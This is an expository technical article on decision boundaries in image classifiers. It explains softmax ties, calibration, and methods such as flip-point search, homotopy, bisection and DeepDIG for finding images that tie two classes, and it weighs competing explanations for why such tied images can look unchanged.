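# Images on a classifier's decision boundary as explanations: when equal class probabilities show no meaningful change

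## What it means for an image to lie between two classes

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. One way to explain a classifier is to find or make a picture at which its answer switches from one class to another. People can then read the picture as showing what separates the two classes. For example, an image between a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 7 ought to show which strokes determine the classifier's answer. A boundary explanation is a picture offered for this purpose that must lie on or very near the point where the answer switches.

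An image can lie exactly between two classes according to a classifier's probabilities and still plainly show one of them. For example, a classifier that sorts pictures into corgis and loaves of bread might assign 0.5 to each class for a photograph that is clearly of a corgi. The corgi and bread example comes from *Bayes-TrEx* (2021), by Booth, Zhou and colleagues, which presents a method for generating images at a chosen level of confidence. Booth and colleagues point out that one can perturb an arbitrary image until the two probabilities are equal, but that such images give little insight into the classifier's typical behaviour because they are unrealistic and unlikely to turn up.

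### Logits, ties and the decision boundary

The classifiers in question are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants come from training on labelled examples. The last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_m e^{z_m}}$$

Dividing the probability of class *a* by that of class *b* cancels their shared softmax denominator and leaves $p_a/p_b = e^{z_a - z_b}$. The exponent, $z_a - z_b$, is the logit gap. The two probabilities are therefore equal exactly when the gap is zero, however many classes there are. If there are only two classes, the gap *g* alone determines the probability, with $p_a = 1/(1+e^{-g})$. A gap of 10 gives 0.99995 and a gap of 0 gives 0.5.

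An image is a tie between two classes when the classifier gives both the same probability and gives no other class a higher one. The two probabilities need not be 0.5. With a thousand classes, 0.3 and 0.3 is also a tie if the remaining 0.4 is spread thinly over the rest. Equal probabilities are not enough if a third class is more likely. Suppose the logits for corgi, bread and fox are 0, 0 and 1.1, which gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The classifier's answer is "fox", and changing the image slightly toward corgi or bread would not alter it. *Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) therefore excludes such cases from the active decision boundary. Anyone producing images that are meant to be ties should check the full list of probabilities, because a search that only makes two of them equal can stop at an image where a third class is more likely.

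The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class switches. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) defines the part of the boundary between two classes as the inputs where an arbitrarily small change can switch the prediction from one to the other. Some researchers call these inputs flip points. They are nearly the same as the inputs where the two classes tie. The exceptions are ties where the gap between the two classes' probabilities falls to zero and then widens again with the same class ahead.

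Lee and colleagues also define a neighbourhood of the boundary by the distance between inputs, which is different from having a small logit gap. Where the gap changes steeply with the pixels, an image can have a large gap, and a probability close to 1, and still be very close to the boundary in pixel distance.

### One equation on 150,528 numbers

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. Requiring corgi and bread to be equally probable imposes one equation on those numbers, that the gap between the two classes equals zero. One equation normally removes one degree of freedom, just as fixing the altitude on a hillside leaves a contour line.

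*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) proves that the inputs at which a continuously differentiable function of *d* variables has a given value form a surface of *d* − 1 dimensions, provided the gradient (the direction of steepest increase) is nonzero at all of them. Applied to the logit gap, this means that the images tied between corgi and bread form a surface of 150,527 dimensions wherever no third class scores as high. Many networks have kinks at which the derivative jumps, but the count still holds on each smooth piece. One can therefore start to change a typical tied image in 150,527 of the 150,528 independent directions without breaking the tie.

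A picture can change a lot while a classifier's confidence stays almost the same. Balasubramanian and colleagues showed this with ResNet-50, a common image network, by moving a photograph of a goose step by step toward a photograph of a Scottish terrier. At each step they removed the part of the change that ran along the gradient, which would have altered the confidence, and added a small correction for curvature. The final image looked like a terrier to people, but the network still classified it as a goose with very high confidence. The experiment kept the confidence fixed at a high value, whereas a tie keeps the difference between two class probabilities fixed at zero, but both constraints leave the same number of directions free. Since the network can be almost certain that a picture of a dog shows a goose, there is little reason to expect equal probabilities for corgi and bread to determine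 what a picture shows.

The corgi photograph can be called a degenerate tie because the classifier gives both classes equal probability even though the image shows no semantic change from the original. A semantic change is a visible change in the features people use to tell the two classes apart, such as a muzzle flattening into crust.

Accepting nearly equal probabilities instead of exactly equal ones does not help, and near-ties are rarer than one might expect from the probabilities. With two classes, a probability between 0.45 and 0.55 corresponds to a gap within about 0.2 of zero, because ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2. Suppose someone morphs a corgi into a loaf of bread over 1,000 frames, and the gap falls at a steady rate from +10 to −10. About 20 frames, or 2%, land in that band, while more than half have a probability above 0.99 for one class. The probabilities therefore appear to jump from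 certainty about the corgi to certainty about the bread, although the scores change smoothly. This abruptness comes from the exponential in softmax and is not evidence that the 20 frames contain a decisive visual feature.

### What a 0.5/0.5 output may reflect

People naturally read class probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 as a sign that the image is ambiguous, meaning that viewers would disagree about its class or be unable to decide. This ambiguity is called aleatoric uncertainty, and more training data does not reduce it because it is in the image itself. The usual example is a sloppily written digit that could be a 4 or a 9.

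A classifier can also give equal probabilities because it lacks evidence, though a lack of evidence often doesn't produce equal probabilities. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) gives the example of a digit classifier shown a picture of clothing. The classifier should be uncertain, because it was trained on no clothing. This epistemic uncertainty would shrink if clothing were added to the training data, but softmax probabilities measure it poorly. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained networks on handwritten digits, including many deliberately ambiguous ones, and then tested them on clothing. They measured the entropy of the probabilities, which is highest when all of them are equal. Entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones well, but it took arbitrary values on clothing. For the same garment, it could be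 low, high or anything in between across networks trained on the same data.

A small change to a clear picture can also produce a tie. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often invisibly, so that the model's answer changes although the correct answer does not. If the same kind of change stops when the two classes have equal probability, the result is a tied image that nobody would find ambiguous. The classifier did not lack evidence either, since it may have given the right class a probability of 0.9999 before the change. *Bayes-TrEx* (2020), an earlier version of the corgi and bread work by Booth, Zhou and colleagues, states that analysing imperceptible perturbations does not help people understand how the network behaves.

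All three situations yield the same pair of numbers, so we cannot distinguish them from the numbers alone. Even when an image looks ambiguous, people and classifiers may divide the classes at different places. In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) generated 300 images ranging from duck to rabbit and had both people and eight classifiers judge them. People switched from "duck" to "rabbit" closer to the middle of the range than the classifiers did. The classifiers mostly favored "rabbit", so an image they put at 0.5 would tend to look more like a duck to a person. (Hu and colleagues rescaled the duck and rabbit probabilities to sum to one, so 0.5 means that the two were equal, not necessarily that they tied for the highest probability.) *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes images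 designed to receive equal probabilities for pairs such as "3" and "7", but people still tended to agree on which digit they saw.

### Calibration

Calibration offers one respectable argument for taking 0.5 at face value, but it describes groups of pictures rather than individual ones. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) calls a classifier calibrated when about a fraction *p* of the predictions it makes with confidence *p* are correct. If the corgi and bread classifier is calibrated, roughly half of the pictures on which it returns 0.5 are corgis. That would still hold if every one of those pictures were clear to people and the classifier could not sort them.

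Dogah also compared classifiers with the spread of human opinion, using 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by an average of 51 people. The standard fix for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number chosen on held-out examples. Dogah fitted that number once to single correct labels and once to the human spread. Fitting to single labels matched people only slightly worse, by 0.002 to 0.003 on a squared-error score. This mildly supports the reading "people would disagree", at least on familiar photographs. But people disagreed comparatively little about these photographs, so the average score is weak evidence about the few near a tie.

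As Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) note in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, temperature scaling leaves the predicted class unchanged. It also preserves ties, because a difference of zero between two logits is still zero after both are divided by the temperature. Doubling the temperature doubles the width of the near-tied band, but the tied corgi stays tied, so recalibrating in this way cannot repair a degenerate tie.

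A calibration measurement also applies only to the kind of input it was made on. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports that models calibrated on one kind of data frequently give unreliable confidence on another. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks and found that improving calibration on shifted data often worsened it on familiar data. But in *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), current-generation networks stayed far better calibrated under shift than older ones.

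That improvement does not carry over to tied images made by search. Calibration tests use images collected without regard to the classifier's output, but a search for a tie selects images because of that output. If a search starts with a thousand clear photographs of corgis and changes each one invisibly until the classifier gives "corgi" a probability of 0.5, all thousand images still show corgis. The classifier is badly miscalibrated on that set, even if it is well calibrated on ordinary photographs.

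### Why explain by the boundary at all

Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020) argue in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* that explanations of a classifier should depend solely on its decision boundary, not on its probabilities. Developers usually optimise classifiers for correct answers, so the probabilities are often uncalibrated and hard to interpret. People are also affected by the decision rather than the probability. Someone refused a mortgage may not care that a better credit score would have lowered their estimated risk of default from 0.62 to 0.61, but would care what it takes to change the bank's decision. Probabilities may also blend the influence of several nearby parts of the boundary and represent none of them accurately.

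Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) reach a similar position, starting from a practical problem, in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*. A common way to explain one prediction is to fit a simple model that imitates the classifier in a small region around the input. They argue for centring the region on the relevant part of the boundary rather than on the input.

The argument about uncalibrated probabilities seems right, and temperature scaling strengthens it, because rescaling the logits changes every unequal pair of probabilities but leaves equal probabilities equal. The mortgage argument is weaker than it looks, because decisions change where probabilities are equal only if the rule is to choose the most probable class. A bank that refuses anyone with more than a 10% risk of default has its boundary at 0.1, where the two probabilities are far from equal, and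 whether a predicted 0.1 matches the real risk again depends on calibration. Image classifiers mostly do choose the most probable class, so the argument holds for them. It shows that the boundary is the right place to look, but gives no reason to think that any particular image there is worth looking at.

The standard form of answer to the mortgage applicant's question is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change to an input that would have led to a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, gives the example of a loan refused at an income of £30,000 that the lender would have granted at £45,000. A semi-factual is a change that leaves the decision the same, such as an increase in income to £35,000 if the lender would still have refused the loan. On a path that starts at a corgi and crosses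 once into bread, the images before the tie are semi-factuals and the images after it are counterfactuals. If even the full change along the path is too small to see, the first counterfactual is also an adversarial example, since the two share a formal definition.

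## How to find an image that ties two classes

A classifier with continuous outputs has no nearest counterfactual, because for any image just past the decision boundary, another image slightly closer to the starting image is also past it. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2020), in *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries*, raise this objection to Wachter and colleagues and look for the nearest tie instead. The distance to the nearest tie is well defined, even if several images are at that distance.

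The same two researchers had already written this search as an optimisation problem in *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points* (2019). Take a starting image $x$ that the classifier assigns to class *a*, and choose another class *b*. Then find the image $\hat{x}$ that solves

$$\min_{\hat{x}} \|\hat{x} - x\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_a(\hat{x}) = z_b(\hat{x}), \quad z_a(\hat{x}) \ge z_k(\hat{x}) \ \text{for every other class } k,$$

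with every pixel value inside the legal range. A digit classifier has ten classes, so each image has nine nearest ties, one with each of the other digits.

### If the gap were linear

If the logit gap were a linear function of the pixels, one formula would solve the problem (leaving aside pixel limits and other classes). Let *g* be the gap at the starting image and *w* its gradient. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives the smallest move that brings the gap to zero:

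$$-\frac{g}{\|w\|^2}\,w, \qquad \text{which has length } \frac{|g|}{\|w\|}.$$

Suppose an image has only two pixels, and the gap is 10 with a gradient of (3, 4). The gradient has length 5, so the tie is 10/5 = 2 away. The move is −10/25 times (3, 4), or (−1.2, −1.6). It changes the gap by 3 × (−1.2) + 4 × (−1.6) = −10, which brings it to zero.

The last layer of most classifiers is linear, so the formula is exact for distances measured in the features that feed that layer. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) finds an equal-probability point by projecting in this feature space, but the point must still be turned into an image. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) also uses a first-order distance in internal features, and warns that a nearby boundary may lie where there are few real examples of the other class.

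The formula can greatly underestimate the distance to a tie when it is applied to pixels. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) tested this kind of estimate on a 12-layer network that separates ships from planes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. They compared the estimates with the distances to the nearest ties their solvers could find. The estimates were too short by about a factor of 2 for ties closer than 0.01, and sometimes by a factor of 20 or more for more distant ones.

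The direction of the gradient was more useful than the estimated length. Following that direction until the network's two outputs were actually equal gave a distance that averaged 1.06 times the distance to the nearest tie. Computing one gradient and searching along one line is therefore a sensible first attempt. It failed for 7% of the images because the line left the range of legal images before reaching a tie.

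*DeepFool* (2015) handles curved boundaries by repeatedly replacing the classifier with its linear approximation at the current image and moving to the nearest boundary of that approximation. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) points out that nothing in this procedure keeps the result close to the starting image, so it typically moves further than necessary. Its own method biases each step back toward the starting image and adds a small extra step to cross the boundary. The extra step is useful for an attack, but it leaves the output slightly past the tie.

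### Why a solver can stop at the wrong tie

The search for the nearest tie is not convex so, unlike in a convex problem, a solution that no small change can improve may not be the best one overall. The tied images form a curved surface that may bend toward the starting image in several places. A solver that moves along the surface stops when every small move takes it further from the starting image, even if another part of the surface is closer. The starting image is still a good place to begin the search.

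Uneven slopes cause a second difficulty. Yousefzadeh (2019), in *Interpreting Machine Learning Models and Application of Homotopy Methods*, notes that a network's output can be very steep in some regions and constant over large areas elsewhere, so gradients can explode or vanish. Softmax adds to the flatness. With two classes, the probability changes with the logit gap at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at a tie but only 0.000045 at a gap of 10. Using the logit gap instead of the probabilities avoids the flatness from softmax, but not the flatness inside the network. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) reports the same problem with a simple gradient attack, which measured the boundary much less effectively from points not close to the training data.

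### The homotopy algorithm

A homotopy method solves an easy version of a problem and then changes it step by step into the hard one, starting each search from the previous solution. In *Deep learning interpretation*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2020) use this method to overcome vanishing and exploding gradients and to find a solution that meets all the conditions. Their easy version is an altered network in which the starting image already ties the two classes, so the nearest tie is at distance zero.

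The method first adjusts the network's neurons. Each neuron applies an S-shaped curve, the error function, whose width is set by a constant. Working through the network layer by layer, the method resets these constants so that, for this image, the slope of every neuron's curve lies between a tiny positive number and 1. It then changes the biases, the constants added to the logits in the last layer, by the smallest amount that ties the two classes with no other class above them. If the two logits differ by 10 after the reset, and no third class would end up above the tie, the higher logit is lowered by 5 and the lower one is raised by 5.

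The algorithm then moves the constants and biases back to their original values in equal steps. After each step it solves for the nearest tie again, starting from the last one it found. The final step restores the original network, so the last tie found is a tie for the original classifier. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary got their best results with one to ten steps. With only one, the method is the same as an ordinary search from the starting image.

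The homotopy algorithm showed its clearest benefit on data that were not images. Yousefzadeh compared it with standard solvers on 1,000 records from a census dataset that mixes numbers with categories. For nearly 60% of the records, the ties they found were at almost the same distance. For most of the rest, the homotopy algorithm found a closer tie, sometimes several times closer. It always found a valid tie, while the other solvers found none for 1.4% of the records. However, it took 8.98 seconds on average, compared with 0.33 seconds for the other solvers. On the images of ships and planes, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found that the algorithms almost always converged to the same point, so it seems reasonable to try a standard solver first for an image classifier. The homotopy algorithm's method of resetting slopes was also designed for neurons that use the error function, and networks with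 other kinds of neurons need their own version.

### Current solvers

Most of the tools for this search now come from research on adversarial examples. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier wrong. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) describes such attacks as iterative, gradient-based solvers for a problem with no closed-form solution, and notes that each distance they return is an upper bound on the true minimum. Running several attacks and keeping the result closest to the original image therefore makes sense.

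These attacks need two adjustments to find a tie between two chosen classes. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, a targeted run steers the search toward a chosen class but counts any misclassification as a success, so a search for a tie between 3 and 7 may end at an 8. The result also usually lies past the boundary, so one has to move back along the line toward the starting image until the two classes have equal probability.

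Fixed-budget attacks are less suited to finding a tie because they aren't designed to stop at one. As *AttackBench* (2024) explains, they make the wrong answer as confident as possible within a permitted size of change. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary ran one on a CIFAR-10 photograph with a budget of 0.5. The network classified the resulting image as a plane at a distance of 0.494, although the nearest tie was only 0.178 away. For another photograph, the nearest tie was 2.14 away, so the same budget could not have changed the class. They see this as a drawback of using the attack to measure a network's weakness.

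### What the nearest ties looked like

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary trained two networks on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. They gave the networks each image as 100 wavelet coefficients, which describe patterns of light and dark at different scales. Both networks classified about 98% of the test images correctly. One network misclassified an 8 as a 3 with a probability of 98%. The nearest tie between 3 and 8 was only 0.16 away from that image, while the ties of 3 with 5, 2 and 4 were 0.56, 0.58 and 2.16 away. Misclassified images were almost always close to a tie, even though more than 73% of them were classified with a probability of at least 80%. Distance to a tie can therefore be informative about a prediction even if the tied image shows nothing meaningful.

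Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also show a tied photograph. The ship-and-plane network in this experiment misclassified a ship as a plane, and they computed the nearest image that tied the two classes. The absolute differences in pixel values added up to 210, and they call these differences "hard to detect by eye". In his thesis, Yousefzadeh prints the difference magnified 50 times. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so if they run from 0 to 255, the average change is about 0.07 of one brightness step. A small change was more likely to be enough here because the network had already misclassified the image, and misclassified images tend to lie near a boundary.

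Ordinary image files store pixel values as whole numbers, so saving an image with changes this small may round away much of the change and break the tie. Anyone who plans to show people a tied image should check the gap again on the saved file. Researchers who study only the geometry can be less strict. For example, *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) does not require its altered images to look natural or to stay within the range of an 8-bit file.

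### Bisection between two images

A much simpler method is bisection, which needs no gradients. It starts from two images that the classifier puts in different classes and blends them in equal parts. It then checks which class the classifier gives the blend, keeps the half of the line between the two images that still has a different class at each end, and repeats the process on that half.

Suppose the gap is +8 at an image of a 3 and −12 at an image of a 7, and changes linearly between them, so the tie is 40% of the way along. Bisection tests midpoints with gaps of −2, +3, +0.5, −0.75, −0.125, +0.19 and +0.03. After these seven halvings, the remaining piece is 1/128 of the original line. Because it contains the tie, every image on it has a gap within 20/128, or about 0.16, of zero. Real gaps don't change linearly, but with two classes bisection still closes in on a tie as long as the gap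 changes continuously. If the line crosses the boundary several times, bisection finds one of the crossings. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found one crossing on the lines between most pairs of ship and plane images, and several on others.

*Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* (2025) still uses bisection, which it takes from Vlassopoulos and colleagues. It applies the method to many pairs of correctly classified examples to collect boundary points for counterfactual explanations.

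With images, the method tends to fail in the opposite way from the nearest tie. The tied blend in the example, 60% of the 3 laid over 40% of the 7, visibly differs from the original 3 but may look like a double exposure. It shows every difference between the two pictures at once, including slant, thickness and position, whether or not the classifier uses them. The choice of pictures fixed the direction of the change, and the classifier determined only the proportion of the blend, so the image explains almost nothing about the classifier.

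### DeepDIG

*Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Karimi, Derr and Tang, 2019) presents DeepDIG, a method meant to find ties that avoid such blends. The probabilities of the two classes must be as close as possible, and the image must resemble a real one. DeepDIG uses autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image and reconstruct it.

DeepDIG trains a first autoencoder to turn an image of class *s* into a close copy that the classifier assigns to class *t*. The training loss is the squared difference between the copy and the original, plus 0.8 times a term that shrinks as the classifier's probability for *t* rises. A second autoencoder turns this copy into another that the classifier assigns to *s* again. The two copies lie close to the boundary, on opposite sides. DeepDIG then bisects between them until the probabilities of *s* and *t* differ by less than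 0.0001, but stops without a result if a midpoint falls into a third class.

Karimi and colleagues compared this method with bisection between random training images of the two classes, and between images that were nearest neighbours in the network's internal features. They used two networks for each of three datasets: MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which each method reached a tie.

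| Classes and network | DeepDIG | Random pairs | Nearest pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, convolutional | 98.7 | 79.3 | 86.5 |
| 1 and 2, fully connected | 99.2 | 48.5 | 22.5 |
| Trouser and pullover, convolutional | 98.9 | 16.0 | 33.5 |
| Trouser and pullover, fully connected | 93.2 | 30.6 | 8.4 |
| Automobile and bird, ResNet | 70.6 | 12.1 | 13.6 |
| Automobile and bird, GoogLeNet | 73.7 | 14.0 | 38.5 |

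Plain bisection failed so often because a third class had the highest probability somewhere on the line between the two images. DeepDIG has an advantage in this comparison because its bisection starts with pairs that are already close to the boundary. Karimi and colleagues also liken the random-pair method to the work of Yousefzadeh and O'Leary. The method does resemble Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's experiments with lines between images, but not their search for the nearest tie, which the table does not test.

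Karimi and colleagues call the blends from plain bisection "sloppy" combinations, with a trouser and a pullover both visible in one picture. They describe DeepDIG's images as indistinguishable from real ones, especially for digits and clothing, though the copies of the CIFAR-10 photographs lost their colours. They judged resemblance by eye.

A tied image can resemble a real image merely by looking like the one it came from. Karimi and colleagues print examples for all 45 pairs of digits, and the ties between 3 and 7 look like whichever digit they started from. DeepDIG avoids the double exposure but produces degenerate ties. These did not matter for its original purpose, which was to measure how complicated the boundary is, but they matter a great deal for an explanation. Later work with a similar aim, such as *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024), searches among the outputs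 of a network that generates realistic pictures.

### Choices to record

Two people can look for an image that ties the same two classes and find very different ones. Anyone who publishes such an image should therefore state how they set up the search.

The distance measure determines how the change is spread across the pixels. In the two-pixel example, minimising ordinary Euclidean distance gave a move of (−1.2, −1.6). Minimising the sum of the absolute changes leaves the first pixel alone and changes the second by −2.5. Minimising the largest single change moves both pixels by about −1.43. In a photograph, minimising the sum tends to give a few strong dots, while minimising the largest change tends to give a faint haze over the whole picture. The space in which one measures distance also matters. A search over 200 wavelet coefficients, as in the second ship-and-plane study, can change an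 image only in ways that those coefficients describe.

The starting image largely determines what the nearest tie looks like, so it helps to run searches starting from images in both classes. In bisection, the second image matters almost as much. For a nonconvex search, the record should also include the solver and its starting point, because another solver may find a closer tie.

A tolerance on the logit gap is easier to compare across classifiers than one on probabilities, because probabilities also depend on the other classes' share. With two classes, DeepDIG's limit of 0.0001 corresponds to a logit gap of about 0.0002. Guaranteeing a gap that small in the bisection example would take 17 halvings instead of seven. Each extra halving requires another run of the classifier, and the ten together make no visible difference to the picture.

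The distance to a tie can vary greatly with the target class. For the 8 that the network classified as a 3, the tie between 3 and 4 was more than 13 times as far away as the tie between 3 and 8. A search without a specified target finds a tie with the nearest class, which may not be the one the reader is asking about.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary account for other classes through a condition on the search, while DeepDIG discards attempts that reach another class. The condition can increase the distance to the nearest tie but never reduce it. Discarding attempts changes which ties remain. When bisection between random automobiles and birds succeeds for only 12% of pairs, the remaining ties come from pairs whose midpoints were never assigned to a third class, and they may not be typical of the boundary between automobiles and birds.

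## Why the nearest tie in a deep network can look unchanged

In the tied ship photograph that Yousefzadeh and O'Leary computed, pixel values differed from the original by far less than one brightness step on average. Researchers have proposed several explanations for how such a small change can produce a tie, some compatible and others conflicting.

### Many small changes add up

Part of the answer is arithmetic. Take a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with 150,528 inputs on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose the logit gap between corgi and bread is 10. Suppose also that the gradient has an average size of 0.02 per input, so that taking a typical input all the way from 0 to 1 would change the gap by only 0.02. If every input moves by the same small amount δ, each in the direction that lowers the gap, the effects add up:

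$$150{,}528 \times 0.02 \times \delta = 10, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \approx 0.0033.$$

An ordinary image file stores 256 levels per colour, which are 1/255, or about 0.0039, apart on a scale from 0 to 1. The tie is therefore less than one level away. These figures are illustrative and do not come from a real network.

Storing an image in whole levels, as a file must, does not rule out such a tie. If every gradient had exactly the average size, changing about 85% of the inputs by one level each would close the same gap.

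The change in the gap depends heavily on the direction in which each input moves. If each input moved up or down by 0.0033 at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the gap would typically change by about 0.026. Random noise can therefore leave a classifier's output almost unchanged even when there is a tie within one grey level.

The number of inputs matters too. A handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs. With the same gap and the same average gradient, each would have to move by 0.64, more than half the range from black to white. (A digit classifier may have much steeper gradients, so this is not a prediction about digits.)

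The calculation assumes that the gap is linear over the whole distance. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's linear estimates of the distance were sometimes too short by a factor of 20 or more. An error that large would raise the change to about 17 grey levels, which people could probably see. Researchers also disagree about how far linearity explains adversarial examples. Freiesleben (2020) recounts in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that Goodfellow and colleagues attributed these examples to the linearity of many models, and that Tanay and Griffin replied that linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient for them.

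The arithmetic starts from a network that responds slightly to every input value. It does not explain why training produces such a network, or why the combined response does not follow the features that people see.

### Boundaries that tilt toward the data

Training checks a classifier's answers only on the training images, which occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. Tanay and Griffin's explanation, as Freiesleben describes it, is that adversarial examples lie slightly outside the real data, close to a tilted decision boundary.

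An example with two pixels shows how this could happen. Suppose the second pixel is 0 in every training image, while the first is −1 for class A and +1 for class B. A classifier that uses only the first pixel sorts all the images correctly. The nearest tie to an image of class A is at distance 1, halfway to class B.

Suppose another classifier scores an image by adding ten times the second pixel to the first. It gives every training image the same score as before, because the second pixel is always 0. But its boundary passes within 0.1 of every training image, and the nearest tie to (−1, 0) is at about (−0.99, 0.10). The first pixel, the only one that distinguishes the classes, has hardly changed.

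No training image would reveal this tilt, and ordinary training would not remove it from a linear classifier. Each training image changes a pixel's weight in proportion to the pixel's value, so the weight on a pixel that is always 0 keeps its random starting value unless something else shrinks it.

The most direct evidence comes from Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*. They measured how far each input was from the boundary in chosen directions, using a version of DeepFool that can change an input only in those directions. Their first test used 10,000 artificial points with 100 coordinates each. One direction separated the two classes perfectly, and the other 99 contained only noise. The table gives the median distance to the boundary for a network with ten hidden layers and for logistic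 regression, a simple linear classifier.

| Directions allowed | Deep network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| The separating direction | 2.50 | 2.49 |
| All 99 noise directions | 12.36 | 38.3 |
| Three of the noise directions | 102 | 193 |

The deep network's boundary was about five times as far away in the noise directions as in the separating direction, so the nearest tie was roughly where it should be. The boundary was much closer when all 99 noise directions were available than when only three were, because many weak responses add up. The network responded more strongly to noise than logistic regression did, but still too weakly to produce a degenerate tie.

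This test is fairly easy for the network, because the noise varied across the training points, which was evidence that those directions did not matter. Tilting concerns directions in which the training data do not vary at all. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues created such directions in CIFAR-10 by removing high frequencies from the images. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad shading (low frequencies) to rapid alternation between neighbouring pixels (high frequencies). They kept only the lower half of the frequencies in each dimension and trained a network on the filtered images.

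The network trained on images without high frequencies became nearly insensitive to those frequencies. If the boundary tilted freely wherever there were no data, it should have come close to the images along some of them. The network classified 89.7% of the ordinary test images correctly, although these contained the high frequencies missing from its training images. A network trained on ordinary images scored 93.0%, and it too lost its sensitivity to high frequencies after brief further training on filtered images.

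This experiment is good evidence against a strong version of the tilting account, but the networks were trained with weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights not needed to fit the training images. Weight decay would also straighten the boundary in the two-pixel example, so the experiment does not rule out tilting in networks trained without it.

### Small changes in the data can move the boundary

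The training data can also leave the boundary uncertain because more than one pattern may separate the classes. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues built a second artificial dataset in which either of two directions could separate them. The classes alternated every 10 units along one direction, while a single straight cut separated them along the other, though the gap there was very narrow.

When the narrow separation was small enough, the network used the alternating pattern and almost ignored the other direction. Once the setting for the size of the narrow separation rose above 0.5, the network suddenly switched to using only the straight cut. Training had therefore not placed the boundary as far as possible from the data, since a boundary halfway between the alternating classes would have been 5 units from every point, several times further than the straight cut.

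Test accuracy was 100% before and after the switch, even though the nearest tie to the same point would lie in a completely different direction afterward.

In a similar experiment on photographs, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took a network trained on CIFAR-10, gave just 100 of its training images the smallest change that altered the network's answer, and continued training with the original labels. The boundary moved much further away from those 100 images in the directions of the changes. It moved far less around 1,000 other images, and test accuracy stayed at 90%. Two equally accurate networks can therefore have very different nearest ties for the same photograph.

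### Patterns that people do not see

A third explanation is that the nearest tie removes useful information that the network relies on to predict the class but that people do not notice. Freiesleben attributes this view to Ilyas and colleagues, who argue that adversarial examples come from patterns in the training data that are highly predictive but easily disturbed.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested ordinary CIFAR-10 networks on images with the high frequencies filtered out, which removes fine detail and leaves the broad shapes. Accuracy fell from 93.0% to 27.5% for one design, from 90.1% to 47.0% for another, and from 89.4% to 61.4% for a third, so these networks must have depended heavily on the detail.

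Invisible patterns can also be coarse. On MNIST and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the boundary was closest in the low frequencies. A search that cannot change fine detail may therefore still find a tie through faint, broad shading.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also tested whether these preferences came from the networks' design. They swapped the high and low frequencies in every image and trained new networks on the result. For MNIST and ImageNet, the directions in which the boundary was close largely swapped too. The boundary followed the information in the data, as expected under the predictive-pattern account.

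For this reason, even the best possible classifier could have ties that look unchanged from the original image. Panahi and colleagues analyse two equally common classes in which each image is its class's average image plus random noise of the same strength in every direction. They prove that the best possible classifier's logit gap is exactly linear, with gradient $m/\sigma^2$, where $m$ is the difference between the average images and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise.

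Suppose the two averages differ by 0.0066 at each of the 150,528 inputs, or about 1.7 grey levels, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.58. The best possible classifier then has a gradient of 0.02 per input and a gap of 10 at the average image of either class, as in the grey-level example. It classifies about 98.7% of images correctly. A real image file could not hold that much noise, so the example is only mathematical. But its nearest ties look unchanged without any tilting or overfitting, and the tied images really are equally likely to belong to either class.

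*Meet You Halfway* (BenShmuel, 2022) gives evidence that tied images still contain information about their original classes. BenShmuel trained a network to separate two classes, such as 3 and 5, and moved every training image to the nearest point on the boundary. A new network, trained from scratch on the moved images with their old labels, still learned to separate them. BenShmuel repeated this for many rounds on digits and on photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An image that ties two classes for one network may therefore not be neutral between them in general. But the networks only had to classify the images they were trained on, so memorisation may explain some of their success.

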